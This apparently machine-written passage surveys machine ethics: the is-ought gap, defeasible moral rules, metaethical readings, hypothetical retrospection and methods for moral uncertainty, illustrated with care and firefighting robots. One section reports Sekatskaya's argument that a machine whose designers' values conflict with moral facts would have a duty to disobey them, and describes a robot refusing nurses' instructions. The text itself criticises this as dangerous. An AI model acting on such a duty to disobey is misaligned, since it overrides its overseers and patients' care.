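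The premise s → O(¬c) is logically equivalent to "either changing the dressing will not cause suffering, or the robot ought not to change it". This has the same form as Prior's sentence and belongs to the third group too. Someone who thinks changing the dressing is painless can accept the premise without taking any moral view. But someone who thinks it will cause suffering can accept the premise only by also accepting that the robot ought not to do it. The premise can help produce a moral conclusion because it is not purely descriptive.

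### Searle's derivation from a promise

In "How to Derive 'Ought' from 'Is'" (1964), John Searle tried to cross the gap by means of a social practice. His derivation has five lines:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

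Searle acknowledged that some steps need further premises. Line 2 follows only in suitable circumstances, since an actor who says the same words on stage makes no promise. Lines 4 and 5 follow only if other things are equal, because Smith might release Jones from the promise, or a more important obligation might override it. Searle held that these premises need not be moral claims. In his view, promising exists only because of rules that make certain words count as taking on an obligation, much as scoring a goal exists only because of the rules of football.

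R. M. Hare objected that those rules introduce the moral claim. An anthropologist can report that a community treats certain words as creating obligations while doubting that its members are really obliged to do anything. Under a duelling code, for example, a gentleman who accepts a challenge places himself under an obligation to fight. If Searle's steps show that Jones ought to pay, they also show that the gentleman ought to fight. Searle could reply that anyone who uses the word "promise" in its ordinary sense has already accepted that promises create obligations, but a duellist could say the same about "challenge".

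The objection affects how designers describe their inputs. A program that treats promises as binding relies on somebody having accepted the practice of promising, even though "Jones promised" may look like an ordinary fact in a database.

### What defeasibility changes

Searle's "other things being equal" is easy to write as a defeasible rule. This also removes a technical objection, because Hume's law and the proof by Restall and Russell concern entailment. The premises of a defeasible rule can be true while its conclusion is false, so a program can use the suffering rule without breaking Hume's law.

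But it could also use a cruelty rule, which is just as well formed: doing *a* would cause suffering ⇒ one ought to do *a*. If nothing in the program opposes this rule, its conclusions will belong to the grounded extension. Hume asked moralists to give a reason for the step from "is" to "ought", and making the rule defeasible (⇒) instead of strict (→) does not provide one.

Defeasible rules about birds also go beyond their premises, but we can check them by counting how many birds fly. To check the suffering rule against cases, somebody has to judge which acts were wrong. People do revise principles that conflict with their firm judgements about cases, and sometimes they revise the judgements instead. This test has some value, but it relies on moral judgements from the start.

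### Where moral assumptions enter

The robot's verdict about the dressing depends on moral assumptions in at least five places.

- *Vocabulary.* Suppose the robot estimates pain on a scale from 0 to 10, and an engineer decides that 4 or more counts as suffering. If the estimate is 3, the suffering rule does not apply. If the program has no term for dignity, no argument can mention it.
- *Rules.* Leaving the dressing on may cause an infection. If the designer includes no rule about infection, the robot will leave the dressing on without detecting any conflict.
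- *Priorities.* With both rules in place, the robot changes the dressing if preventing infection ranks above avoiding pain, and leaves it on if the ranking is the other way round.
- *Conflicts.* Suppose the infection rule concludes that the robot ought to prevent infection. This does not contradict the conclusion that it ought not to change the dressing until the modeller adds that nothing else would prevent infection. The modeller also decides whether the attack runs in both directions. Hal's verdict when neither he nor Carla had money depended on an attack that ran in only one.
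- *Acceptance.* With no priority between the rules, the grounded extension supports neither verdict. A robot that acts only on a verdict will leave the dressing on, so the patient bears the risk of infection. A robot that picks one preferred extension may change it.

An ethics committee would probably ask to see the rules and the priorities, but it might never see the pain threshold, which the engineer could have set while calibrating a sensor.

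### Jørgensen's dilemma

Another problem is whether "ought" sentences can be premises or conclusions in a valid argument. In the late 1930s the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen considered this argument: "Keep all your promises. This is one of your promises. So keep it." It looks valid, but an argument is usually called valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and commands are neither true nor false. Either validity is something other than preserving truth, or nothing follows from a command. If moral conclusions resemble commands, the same dilemma applies to everything these programs derive.

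Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished a norm from a statement that some body of norms includes it. The sentence "the robot ought not to change the dressing" can express either. As a statement about the hospital's rules, it is true or false, so ordinary logic applies. Read this way, a program's output is only a statement of what its rules support. Because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", a nurse cannot infer from this fact alone whether to follow those rules.

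In David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic (2000), a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and an obligation. The logic takes facts as input and gives obligations as output, and it never assigns a norm a truth value.

Argumentation also partly avoids the dilemma. Dung's tests depend only on which arguments defeat which, so they apply whether or not the conclusions can be true. But the modeller still has to decide which conclusions conflict. "Stand up" and "sit down" conflict because nobody can obey both at once, not because they contradict each other as two statements of fact might. The modeller therefore has to work out which actions are possible together, and claims about that are true or false. Jørgensen similarly proposed separating the demand in a command from the description of what it demands, and applying logic to the description.

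### Three readings of a derived "ought"

Suppose the program accepts O(¬c). What this means depends on what moral claims are.

Realists hold that there are moral facts, which make moral claims true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, O(¬c) is a claim about such a fact. The suffering rule is a fallible guide to that fact, like a rule for diagnosing infection from a fever, so its conclusion may be false even if no argument defeats it. Restall and Russell's proof is compatible with this view. "The glass contains water" does not logically entail "the glass contains hydrogen", yet there cannot be water without hydrogen. Some realists think that facts about wellbeing make acts right or wrong through a similar connection, which people must discover because logic alone cannot establish it.

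For a constructivist, a moral claim is true because a suitable procedure would lead to it, such as an agreement among people who do not know their own position in society. If the program carries out the right procedure, its conclusion does not have to match any further fact. The contest over the secret cigarette can be read this way because it tests whether anyone has a strong enough objection. The method of Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in which norms emerge from reasoning about particular situations, can too, although a realist could call the same process discovery. The constructivist still has to say why one procedure is the right one, since different procedures can give different results. For example, total utility and maximin led to different choices when the high earner, the tax evader and the low earner chose a moral theory.

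Expressivists think moral sentences express attitudes or plans rather than describe moral facts. The robot presumably has no attitude to causing pain, so O(¬c) expresses the attitude of the people who adopted its rules. The suffering rule is their commitment to disapprove of an act once they believe it causes suffering, which fits well with treating the rule as a rule of inference.

Peter Geach raised a difficulty for this view in the 1960s. Someone can accept that if tormenting the cat is wrong, then getting a younger brother to torment it is wrong, without disapproving of either. So "tormenting the cat is wrong" must mean something inside the conditional even when it expresses no attitude there. Programs use such conditionals whenever they apply deontic detachment, which derives one obligation from another. Simon Blackburn replied that to accept the conditional is to disapprove of people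 who condemn the first act but tolerate the second. Critics answer that this combination of attitudes may be objectionable without being illogical.

The three views also explain ties differently. For a realist, Sophie's two preferred extensions could mean either that the program lacks some moral knowledge or that neither duty prevails. A constructivist could say that the procedure leaves the choice open, and an expressivist could say that the people behind the rules have no settled plan for such a case.

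### Particularism and hedged principles

Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral thought needs principles like the suffering rule. His position, particularism, starts from the observation that the same feature can count differently in different cases. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but if the borrower learns that the lender stole it from a library, he may have no reason at all to give it back to the lender. A feature that usually counts in favour of an act can even count against it. The pleasure an act gives is usually a reason for it, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse.

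Defeasible rules can represent both kinds of change. For the stolen book, the theft undercuts the rule about borrowing. For the torturer, the modeller needs an undercutting argument against the usual rule about pleasure and a second rule under which cruel pleasure counts against an act. Horty uses default theories to argue that such variation does not refute principles. Whether a feature is a reason depends on everything else in the theory, even though it consists of general rules.

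Dancy can answer that Horty has shown only that rules *could* produce the variation we find, and a particularist doubts that any finite list of rules and exceptions does. Defeasible rules also assume that each feature normally counts in one direction, as suffering counts against an act unless something interferes. Dancy allows that some reasons may work like this, but he denies that morality depends on such reasons.

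One reply is to explain the exceptions instead of listing them. Pekka Väyrynen's hedged principles (2009) hold only where the relation that explains them is present. If borrowing something is a reason to return it because the lender has a right to it, the principle does not apply when a thief lends stolen goods, and theft does not have to be listed as an exception. Similarly, if causing suffering is wrong because it imposes on people something they have not accepted, a single undercutting rule could state that the suffering rule does not apply to suffering a person has accepted. That rule would cover hard athletic training, tattoos and painful treatment to which a patient consents.

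The hedge makes a program less dependent on its designer's foresight, but the same problem arises in the explanation. A destitute worker may accept painful and degrading work because his family would otherwise starve, and many people would still hold his employer responsible for his suffering. The designer must then define real acceptance, and Dancy can ask whether that definition has exceptions too. At some point the program has to apply a rule without checking for further exceptions.

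### Unique answers and objectivity

These programs often return a single answer, but a single answer is not necessarily objective. Suppose one program contains only the suffering rule and another only the cruelty rule. Given that changing the dressing will hurt, each program builds one moral argument, finds nothing that defeats it and accepts it, but the two programs reach opposite conclusions.

Uniqueness therefore shows only that the inputs determine the answer. Anyone who runs the program on the same inputs will get the same result, which is a limited kind of objectivity and useful for checking the program's work. The arguments that Atkinson and Bench-Capon call objectively acceptable meet a stronger condition, since they remain acceptable however an audience ranks the values. But every audience still works with the same arguments, attacks and list of values. A moral realist wants something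 still stronger, an answer that would be right even if everyone's inputs were wrong.

Showing that a set of values is coherent does not establish what we ought to do. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that experts who disagree about ethics could each write an internally coherent list of values, and we would still have to decide which list was correct. Agreement among reasoners who started from different lists would be more persuasive than coherence.

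### Would reasoning agents agree?

Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, argues in a series of forum posts that we should expect such agreement from a certain class of agents. These agents have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, learn from them, and can reason about their own behaviour. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Correct beliefs are generally more useful than false ones, so an agent that learns from experience comes to rely on reliable ways of gaining knowledge and to act on what it learns.
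2. It learns from its own experience that extreme suffering seems important.
3. It realises that others can suffer in the same way.
4. It concludes that preventing extreme suffering matters, whoever would suffer.
5. It therefore acts on that conclusion.

Campolo supports the fourth step with a thought experiment. In the first case, you learn that you will suffer greatly unless you press a button, and you press it. In the second, a stranger you will never meet will suffer instead, and you will feel no guilt or pity if you do nothing. Campolo expects most people to press the button again, and takes this as a sign that the judgement comes from reasoning rather than from a peculiarly human emotion.

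The formal parts of the posts contain no rule with an "ought" in its conclusion. In one model, a function f assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial f, but the agent can revise it by reasoning. The nearest thing to a practical rule is the definition of rational action, which says that an agent that has reliably learned that X is better than Y does X. This rule takes the agent from a value judgement to an action. Hume was troubled by an earlier step, from facts about suffering to the judgement that one outcome is better, and the model does not specify the reasoning for that step.

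A later version of the argument borrows the "wanton" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A wanton acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which desire that is. In the model, each force on the agent gives every available action a number, and the agent performs the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent can keep its food or share it, and the numbers are listed in that order. Hunger contributes (4, 0), habit (1, 1), and what seems worth doing (0, 3). The totals are 5 and 4, so the agent keeps the food. If further reasoning raises the last force to (0, 5), the totals become 5 and 6, and the agent shares.

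In this version, the agent eventually prefers to be guided by reliable judgements of what is worth doing, and so stops being a wanton. It could reach that preference by considering that some things might be good or bad in themselves. If some things are, acting accordingly is worthwhile, and if nothing is, no other preference matters either. This reasoning supports looking for intrinsic value, but it does not show that suffering is bad, since suffering could be what has positive value. The argument therefore includes an explicit assumption that agents of this kind agree on reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing.

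The fourth step of the original argument is open to a similar doubt. People who press the button for a stranger grew up among others who taught them to help, and a thought experiment that removes their pity does not remove that training. An agent can also know exactly how much a stranger will suffer without caring, as some psychopaths seem to. Critics have proposed an agent that judges every change to itself by how many stamps it would collect as a result, and so would have no reason to adopt a concern for suffering. Campolo replied that the argument is about conscious agents. That answers the example, but a designer whose machine is not conscious needs some other reason to expect agreement.

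The forum posts also propose an experiment in which researchers would train a language model on text without moral philosophy or politics, teach it to solve non-moral problems, and then ask it to compare the cases for and against thinking that some things matter. A trial of the last step with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an answer in favour of a form of realism. But that model had learned from human moral writing and received moral training, so its answer cannot show what a reasoner would conclude without them. Ordinary text also contains a great deal of praise and blame, much of which would remain after the philosophy was removed.

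*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, another forum post, tries to replace the dispute over moral facts with questions that psychologists could investigate. Can arguments lead people to radically different moral views that they are satisfied with? Could some series of arguments bring everyone to the same view? If so, is there only one such view? The answers would affect what designers should do. If arguments can change people's views but would not lead everyone to agree, the post suggests letting people vote on ways of reasoning about value as well as on outcomes. If everyone could come to agree on any of several sets of rules, settling on one of them might be enough.

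People may never reach a final moral view, because one series of arguments might move them from view X to view Y and another might move them back. Even if everyone settled on the same view, a realist could say that they were all mistaken, and an anti-realist could explain the agreement by shared upbringing or biology. Agreement is better evidence of a common truth when the reasoners have had little influence on one another, and machines trained on the same human writing do not meet that condition.

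### Designing for moral facts

Even if nobody can establish whether moral facts exist, a designer can ask which assumption would do the least damage if wrong. Worley (2019) takes this approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with broad, human-like abilities, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. Worley prioritizes avoiding false positives, which are designs that people believe to be safe when they are not, and concludes that it is riskier to design on the assumption that moral facts exist.

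The main example has only two people. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie, so both can have what they want. But suppose there are no moral facts, and the machine wrongly takes the Golden Rule to be one. It may reason that Alice should go without cake because she wants others to go without it, and that Bob should likewise go without pie, which would leave both with nothing.

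The designer could also make the opposite mistake and build a machine that denies moral facts in a world where the Golden Rule is a moral fact. The machine learns that Alice and Bob both value fairness and adopts fairness as its norm. One day Alice wants pie and Bob wants cake. Fairness permits the machine to let both eat both foods or to let neither eat either, but in Worley's example only the second option agrees with the Golden Rule. The machine may choose wrongly, but it still gets some indirect information about the moral facts from human values. Worley therefore expects this mistake to do less harm, and recommends a third design that takes no position on whether moral facts exist and adopts norms provisionally.

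Alice and Bob go hungry in the example because the machine treats the Golden Rule as certain and applies it crudely. This does not show that realism is to blame, since a realist designer could enter the Golden Rule as a defeasible rule and let Alice's stated wishes defeat it, and a designer who denied that moral facts exist could still make the rule an axiom. The case for holding moral rules provisionally is strong, but it applies to both kinds of designer.

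Worley also measures success by how well the machine satisfies human preferences, and says the machine need not follow moral facts that contradict them. A realist who thinks that some preferences are wicked would reject that measure. Worley does accept that a designer cannot avoid all normative assumptions, citing a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that no program can work out people's values from their behaviour alone. For example, someone who eats cake every day may value it or may be failing to resist it, and the behaviour is the same either way.

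Sekatskaya sees more promise in moral facts. If they resemble mathematical facts, humans and machines that reason well have a decent chance of discovering the same ones, and a machine that is a genuine moral agent would follow them without being forced to. Sekatskaya does not claim this is certain, because we don't yet know what the moral facts are or how anyone would discover them. On this view, if the machine found that its designers' list of values conflicted with the moral facts, it would have a duty to disobey its designers.

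The comparison with mathematics is least convincing for the deepest moral disagreements. Mathematicians who accept the same axioms can check each other's proofs, but people who disagree about the suffering rule disagree about something closer to an axiom. Agreement about moral facts would not guarantee good behaviour either. Sekatskaya stresses that recognising an obligation does not compel anyone to fulfil it, and that a free agent can do wrong. So a machine could find the right values and still not follow them.

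A false positive would also be most dangerous when it concerns the duty to disobey. Suppose the care robot concludes that causing suffering is always wrong and refuses to change the dressing, whatever the nurses say. It would refuse in the same way whether it had discovered a moral fact or made a mistake. If it keeps a record of its arguments, the nurses can at least see that it treated the suffering rule as strict and did not consider the infection.

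## Uncertainty about outcomes and about morality

If the nurses replaced the care robot's strict rule about suffering with two unranked defeasible rules, one about pain and one about infection, the robot would reach no verdict on the dressing. There are four quite different things that might lie behind this:

- *Missing facts.* The wound may already be infected, and nobody has taken a swab.
- *Chancy outcomes.* The swab is clean, but the wound may or may not become infected overnight if the old dressing stays on.
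- *Moral doubt.* The nurses know how much the change will hurt and how likely an infection is. They are unsure whether pain that the robot causes counts for more than an illness that it fails to prevent.
- *A true dilemma.* One sterile dressing is left, and two patients have equal claims to it.

In the first case, a swab would remove the doubt. In the second, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the third, the doubt would remain even if the nurses knew every non-moral fact, and philosophers call this moral uncertainty. In the fourth, there is nothing left to find out, and tossing a coin may be the fairest response. Dung's graph does not record why two arguments are tied, so a designer who wants the robot to respond differently in each case has to store the reason separately.

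A machine that lacks facts must often rely on conflicting testimony. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from other agents. One says that a claim is true, another says that it is false, and a third says that the agent should believe neither and instead accept a different claim as likely to some degree. The agent may have to act before anyone can check these reports.

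### Strength and probability

The man at the roadside knows he promised to meet his friend. The stranger's injury outweighs the promise, but the man's pro tanto ought to meet his friend is certain, and he owes the friend an apology. Now suppose nobody is injured, and the man remembers the conversation so dimly that he thinks there is a 5% chance he agreed to meet. This time the ought is improbable, and nothing outweighs it. If he stays at home, he probably owes his friend nothing, and a telephone call would settle whether he agreed. A program that recorded both oughts as "weak" could not determine whether he should apologise or telephone.

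An ought that probably does not apply can also outweigh one that certainly does. For example, a 5% chance that someone is trapped in a burning car is a good reason for an agent to stop and check, even if this makes it late for a friend who is certainly waiting.

A program also does not assign a probability to an argument by accepting it. Suppose the man's argument for stopping has three premises: the shape by the road is a person, the person is hurt, and nobody has called an ambulance. If the premises are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If nothing attacks the argument, the grounded extension contains it whether each premise is 80% or 99% likely.

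Some systems attach numbers to arguments, and users can easily mistake these for probabilities. In OSCAR, a reasoning program by the philosopher John Pollock, every input statement has a strength between 0 and 1. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that Pollock firmly denied that these strengths were probabilities, and they follow different rules. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for stopping has a strength of 0.8 rather than 0.51. An argument that the person is hurt could have strength 0.8 while an argument that the person is not hurt had strength 0.7, although the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. A second independent witness would make the injury more probable. But Pollock rejected the view that two arguments for a conclusion can support it more strongly than either does alone, according to Knoks (2023), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat,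 and Abstract Argumentation*.

Confusing acceptance with probability can be dangerous when the agent has to act. Risberg's *Ethics and the Question of What to Do* discusses a case devised by Frank Jackson. Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to give him drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better. If the evidence slightly favoured B as the cure, a program that accepted the better-supported argument and then treated its conclusion as a fact would give John drug B and might well kill him.

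### Looking back from each possible outcome

When outcomes are uncertain, a program has to compare what each action might lead to. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does this with arguments, following a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The procedure is to imagine looking back on a decision from each possible outcome, and to seek a choice that one could defend from all of them.

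The modeller supplies the possible actions and, for each action, its *branches*, which are the ways events could unfold afterwards, each with a probability. The modeller also supplies the moral standards, in two forms. A *utility class* is a group of goods and harms with comparable values. The classes are ranked by importance, and no amount of good in a lower class can make up for a loss in a higher one. A *forbidden state* is something a duty rules out, such as deceiving someone.

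The program builds one argument from the endpoint of each branch. Each argument is that the action was acceptable given that it led to this result with this probability. The program then compares a branch x of one action with a branch y of another by asking two critical questions.

1. Did x turn out worse than y, by having lower utility or by containing a violation that y avoids?
2. Was this foreseeable, in that x's action did not have the better prospects beforehand?

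If both answers are yes, y attacks x. For utility, "prospects" means expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For a forbidden state, it means the probability of avoiding the violation. Kolker and colleagues added the attacks, since Hansson gave no steps for comparing branches. They say an attack represents "negative retrospection". Like Hansson, they avoid the word "regret", because people can regret things they could not have foreseen.

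An action's acceptability is the total probability of those of its branches that nothing attacks. The program chooses the action with the highest acceptability.

In Hansson's example, someone can either take an apple or toss a coin, winning a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. The holiday belongs to a higher utility class than the apple.

| Branch | Probability | Holiday | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
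| Take the apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss and win | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss and lose | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The winning branch attacks the apple, because a holiday is better than an apple and tossing the coin offered the better chance of a holiday. The apple does not attack the losing branch, even though an apple is better than nothing, because the person who tossed the coin can answer that it gave an even chance of something far more valuable. The coin therefore has an acceptability of 1 and the apple has 0, so the program tosses the coin.

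The procedure also gives the right answer for Jill. If all the outcomes are in one class, with partial relief worth 6, a cure 10 and death −1,000, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then B and C each have an expected utility of −495. A cure is better than partial relief, but drug A has much better prospects than B or C, so neither cure attacks drug A. Drug A attacks both branches in which John dies. It has an acceptability of 1, and B and C have 0.5 each.

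Choosing the action with the highest expected utility would have given the same answer. This is always true when there is one utility class, no forbidden state, and one action with a higher expected utility than any other. Nothing can attack that action, because it always had the best prospects. Every other action has at least one branch that is worse than some branch of the best action, and that branch has no defence. In such cases, the arguments explain the choice without changing it; they can change it only when there are several utility classes or a forbidden state.

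Hansson goes beyond a single number because some goods are not proportional to each other. A thousand apples may not be worth a holiday in Hawaii. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which few people believe. Separate classes avoid such sums, but if the holiday is in the higher class, the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a one-in-a-million chance of it. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that a higher class takes priority however small the chance, and that expected utility clearly has some role.

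### The library test

Kolker and his co-authors tested the program on an automated university library. A student logs on to revise the night before a test. The system detects that all the other students, who started revising a month ago, borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book or ignore this information.

Recommending the book means using the other students' data without permission. If the library recommends it, the student has a 60% chance of using it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it, so the overall chance of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. There is also a 5% chance that the other students discover how the library used their records. If the library ignores the pattern, the student has a 30% chance of passing and there is nothing to discover. The table shows the comparison behind each of the five tests.

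| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | expected utility 0.54 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −1 | expected utility 0.49 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, discovery −5 | expected utility 0.29 | 0.3 | ignore |
| Discovery (−1) is in a higher class than passing (1) | expected utility −0.05 in the higher class | 0 | ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, misusing data is forbidden | acceptability 0 | 0.3 | ignore |

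In the third test, a difference of 0.01 decides the matter. The program also accepts verbal estimates, using a scale that Sherman Kent devised for intelligence reports, on which "almost certainly not" means 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. If a librarian described the risk of discovery in those words, recommending the book would have an expected utility of 0.44 at the bottom of the range and −0.06 at the top, so the estimate would be too imprecise to settle which action is better.

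In the fourth test, the size of the risk makes no difference. The library would still ignore the book even if the chance of discovery were one in a million.

The last test combines two moral theories that produce opposing attacks. Branches in which the library recommends the book and the student passes attack the branch in which the library ignores the book and the student fails. That branch attacks them back because they involve misusing data. Under Kolker and colleagues' account, both attacks stand, so ignoring the book has an acceptability of only 0.3, which comes from the branch in which the student passes anyway. Their published pseudocode instead cancels opposing attacks between the same two branches, which would make ignoring the book fully acceptable.

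Both ways of handling attacks lead to the same choice here, but they can lead to different ones. Suppose we add a ban on gambling to the example of the apple and the coin. If both kinds of attack stand, something attacks every branch and the two actions tie at 0. If opposing attacks cancel, the program takes the apple.

Somebody has to supply all the branches for this version of the program. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of decisions and applies it to the case of Hal's lost insulin, now with probabilities. Hal's next delivery is two hours away. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and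 a 10% chance that both die.

If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for taking the insulin at once, −8 for waiting one hour before taking it, and −8.4 for waiting both hours. A utilitarian would therefore tell Hal to take the insulin at once. Taking it would be wrong under a theory that forbids theft. The people who approve the system can rank the theories, with ties allowed.

A ranking does not show how confident anyone is in each theory. Without a ranking, as in the library test, a theory that hardly anyone believes can attack as effectively as one that everyone accepts.

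### Expected choiceworthiness

The best-known proposal for moral uncertainty, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats it like uncertainty about outcomes. The agent has a *credence* in each moral theory, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory assigns every action a number, its *choiceworthiness*, which is positive for good actions and negative for bad ones. For each action, the agent multiplies each theory's number by its credence in that theory and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

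Suppose the care robot could cheer up a patient with a small lie. It has a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which the lie is a gain of 1, and 0.1 in a theory on which it is a loss of 100. The lie's expected choiceworthiness is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1.

Saying nothing scores 0 on both theories, so the robot says nothing, although it is 90% confident that lying would be better.

A theory that the agent considers almost certainly false can control what it does if the theory assigns high enough stakes, a problem called *fanaticism*. The credence can be as small as we like, provided that the stakes grow to match. With a credence of 0.001 in a loss of 10,000, the total is still about −9. At higher credences, the result may look like ordinary caution, since most people would want the robot to keep quiet if the lie had a 10% chance of causing a serious accident.

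*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot in a burning building. Through an open door on the right, the robot sees one collapsed person, who will die unless it controls the flames. There is a 50% chance that four residents are still behind a closed door on the left. The robot has time for only one room. It has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in a form of deontology, a theory based on duties, which requires it to save anyone it finds in immediate danger.

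| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right room, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours the left one. The utilitarian scores already include the uncertainty about outcomes, which is the 50% chance that the residents have escaped. They favour the left room because an expected two lives there count for more than one on the right. The robot accounts for its uncertainty about morality afterwards, through its credences in the theories.

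A theory with a low credence can decide the result without fanaticism. If two theories have nearly equal credence and exactly opposite scores, a third theory with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. Szabo and his co-authors therefore define fanaticism as a feature of the method for combining theories. A method is fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the whole ranking of actions, overriding the original theories. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small. So is judging each action by the lowest score that any theory gives it, which ignores credences.

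### Trimming, medians and votes

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. One, the *trimmed mean*, sorts the theories by their scores for an action, drops theories from the bottom and top, up to a chosen credence k at each end, and averages the remaining scores. With k at 0.1, the firefighting robot drops deontology and enters the left room. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is not fanatical at level k or below, but is fanatical at every higher level.

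The *highest median* goes further and gives each action its middle score, with at most half of the total credence on theories that score the action higher and at most half on theories that score it lower. It is not fanatical at any level below 0.5, and the robot also goes left under this rule.

Both methods achieve this by giving less weight to the stakes. Suppose an action is a gain of 1 under a theory with a credence of 0.51, and a loss of a million under a theory with a credence of 0.49. The median is a gain. Trimming has a different fault, because it drops whole theories. With k at 0.1, the theory under which the robot's lie is wrong drops out at a credence of 0.1, so the lie comes out as a gain, but at a credence of 0.11 the theory counts in full and the lie scores about −10. Nobody can measure confidence in a moral theory that precisely. Szabo and colleagues expect a moderate amount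 of trimming to be the best compromise, but leave the details to later work.

All these methods also require a common scale across moral theories. A loss of 100 under one theory must matter a hundred times as much as a gain of 1 under another, and it is unclear what would make such a comparison correct.

Voting doesn't need a common scale, since a vote requires only a preferred action. If each theory has votes in proportion to its credence, the lie wins by 90 votes to 10. A simple majority ignores the stakes, so Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman devised a voting system for learning agents in which each theory has a limited budget of votes. The budget prevents a theory from winning merely because its numbers are enormous. Kolker and colleagues describe this system in their later paper.

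A budget could still reflect the stakes if it had to last for, say, ten decisions. If the larger theory's 90 votes are spread evenly, it has 9 for each decision. The smaller theory can win one decision if all 10 of its votes go there, but it then has none for the other nine. Kolker and colleagues object that Ecoffet and Lehman's system has trouble comparing theories that score actions with theories that only permit or forbid them.

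### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

For a moral realist, a credence of 0.1 in a moral theory is a judgement that the theory has a 10% chance of being true. A constructivist can be unsure what the right procedure would lead to. It is less clear what someone who denies that there are moral facts could be unsure about.

Someone certain that nothing is right or wrong has no moral uncertainty in this sense, but an agent that only suspects this faces a technical problem. William MacAskill has noted that if nothing has moral value, the value of each action is undefined rather than zero. An average with an undefined term is itself undefined, so even a 1% credence in this view would prevent the agent from calculating any action's expected choiceworthiness. A program with a fixed list of theories avoids the problem only because its designer left this view off the list.

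Michael Smith argued in 2002 that moral judgements vary both in how wrong the act seems and in how sure the person is. A person may be certain that breaking a trivial promise is slightly wrong, and unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. An expressivist can use the strength of an attitude such as disapproval to represent how wrong the act seems, but then needs something else to represent how sure the person is. The same distinction applies to the two oughts of the man at the roadside, one of which is outweighed and the other improbable.

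Szabo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining credence, in their formal model, as the degree to which a society supports a theory. The firefighting robot's credence of 0.01 in deontology then means that very few of the people it serves favour deontology, which can be true whether or not there are moral facts.

This reading also changes which methods for combining theories are good. A cautious agent has reason to avoid an act if 0.1 is the chance that it is terribly wrong. But if 0.1 is the share of people who think the act terribly wrong, letting them decide gives a small minority a veto, while following the median view gives the majority complete control. The robot's designer then faces the same question as designers who have to weigh several people's claims.

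A designer who cannot decide between expected choiceworthiness and the median could have a credence of 0.5 in each, but would then need another method to combine their recommendations. Philosophers often reply that "ought" has several senses. An agent objectively ought to do what the true theory requires, and subjectively ought to do what makes sense given its doubts. Risberg responds with Michael Zimmerman's variation on Jill's case, in which an adviser tells Jill that she objectively ought to give drug A, that in view of her beliefs she ought to give B, and that in view of her evidence she ought to give C. Jill still has to give John one drug, and being told that she objectively ought to follow the objective ought doesn't help her choose.

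Risberg concludes that the question of what *to do* differs from every question about what one ought to do. One answers it by forming an intention, and no belief can answer it, even if there are moral facts and one knows them all. This explains how deliberation can stop without another "ought". But it doesn't help a designer choose between the mean and the median, and a realist can insist that one sense of "ought" takes priority.

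### When equally reliable judges disagree

Disagreement is a common source of moral doubt. Knoks models how a reasoner should respond when someone equally reliable reaches a different conclusion, starting with a non-moral example. Two friends always add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Both are good at mental arithmetic, and when they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates that each owes $43, and the other calculates $45. According to *conciliatory* views, each should become much less confident in their answer.

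Knoks writes this as two rules in a default theory:

- Reasoning rule: my best reasoning suggests X ⇒ X.
- Disagreement rule: an equally reliable person genuinely disagrees about X ⇒ the reasoning rule does not apply to X.

The disagreement rule undercuts the first friend's reasoning for $43 without showing that $43 is wrong. It also doesn't support $45 or a compromise of $44, so the first friend is left without a belief about the right amount.

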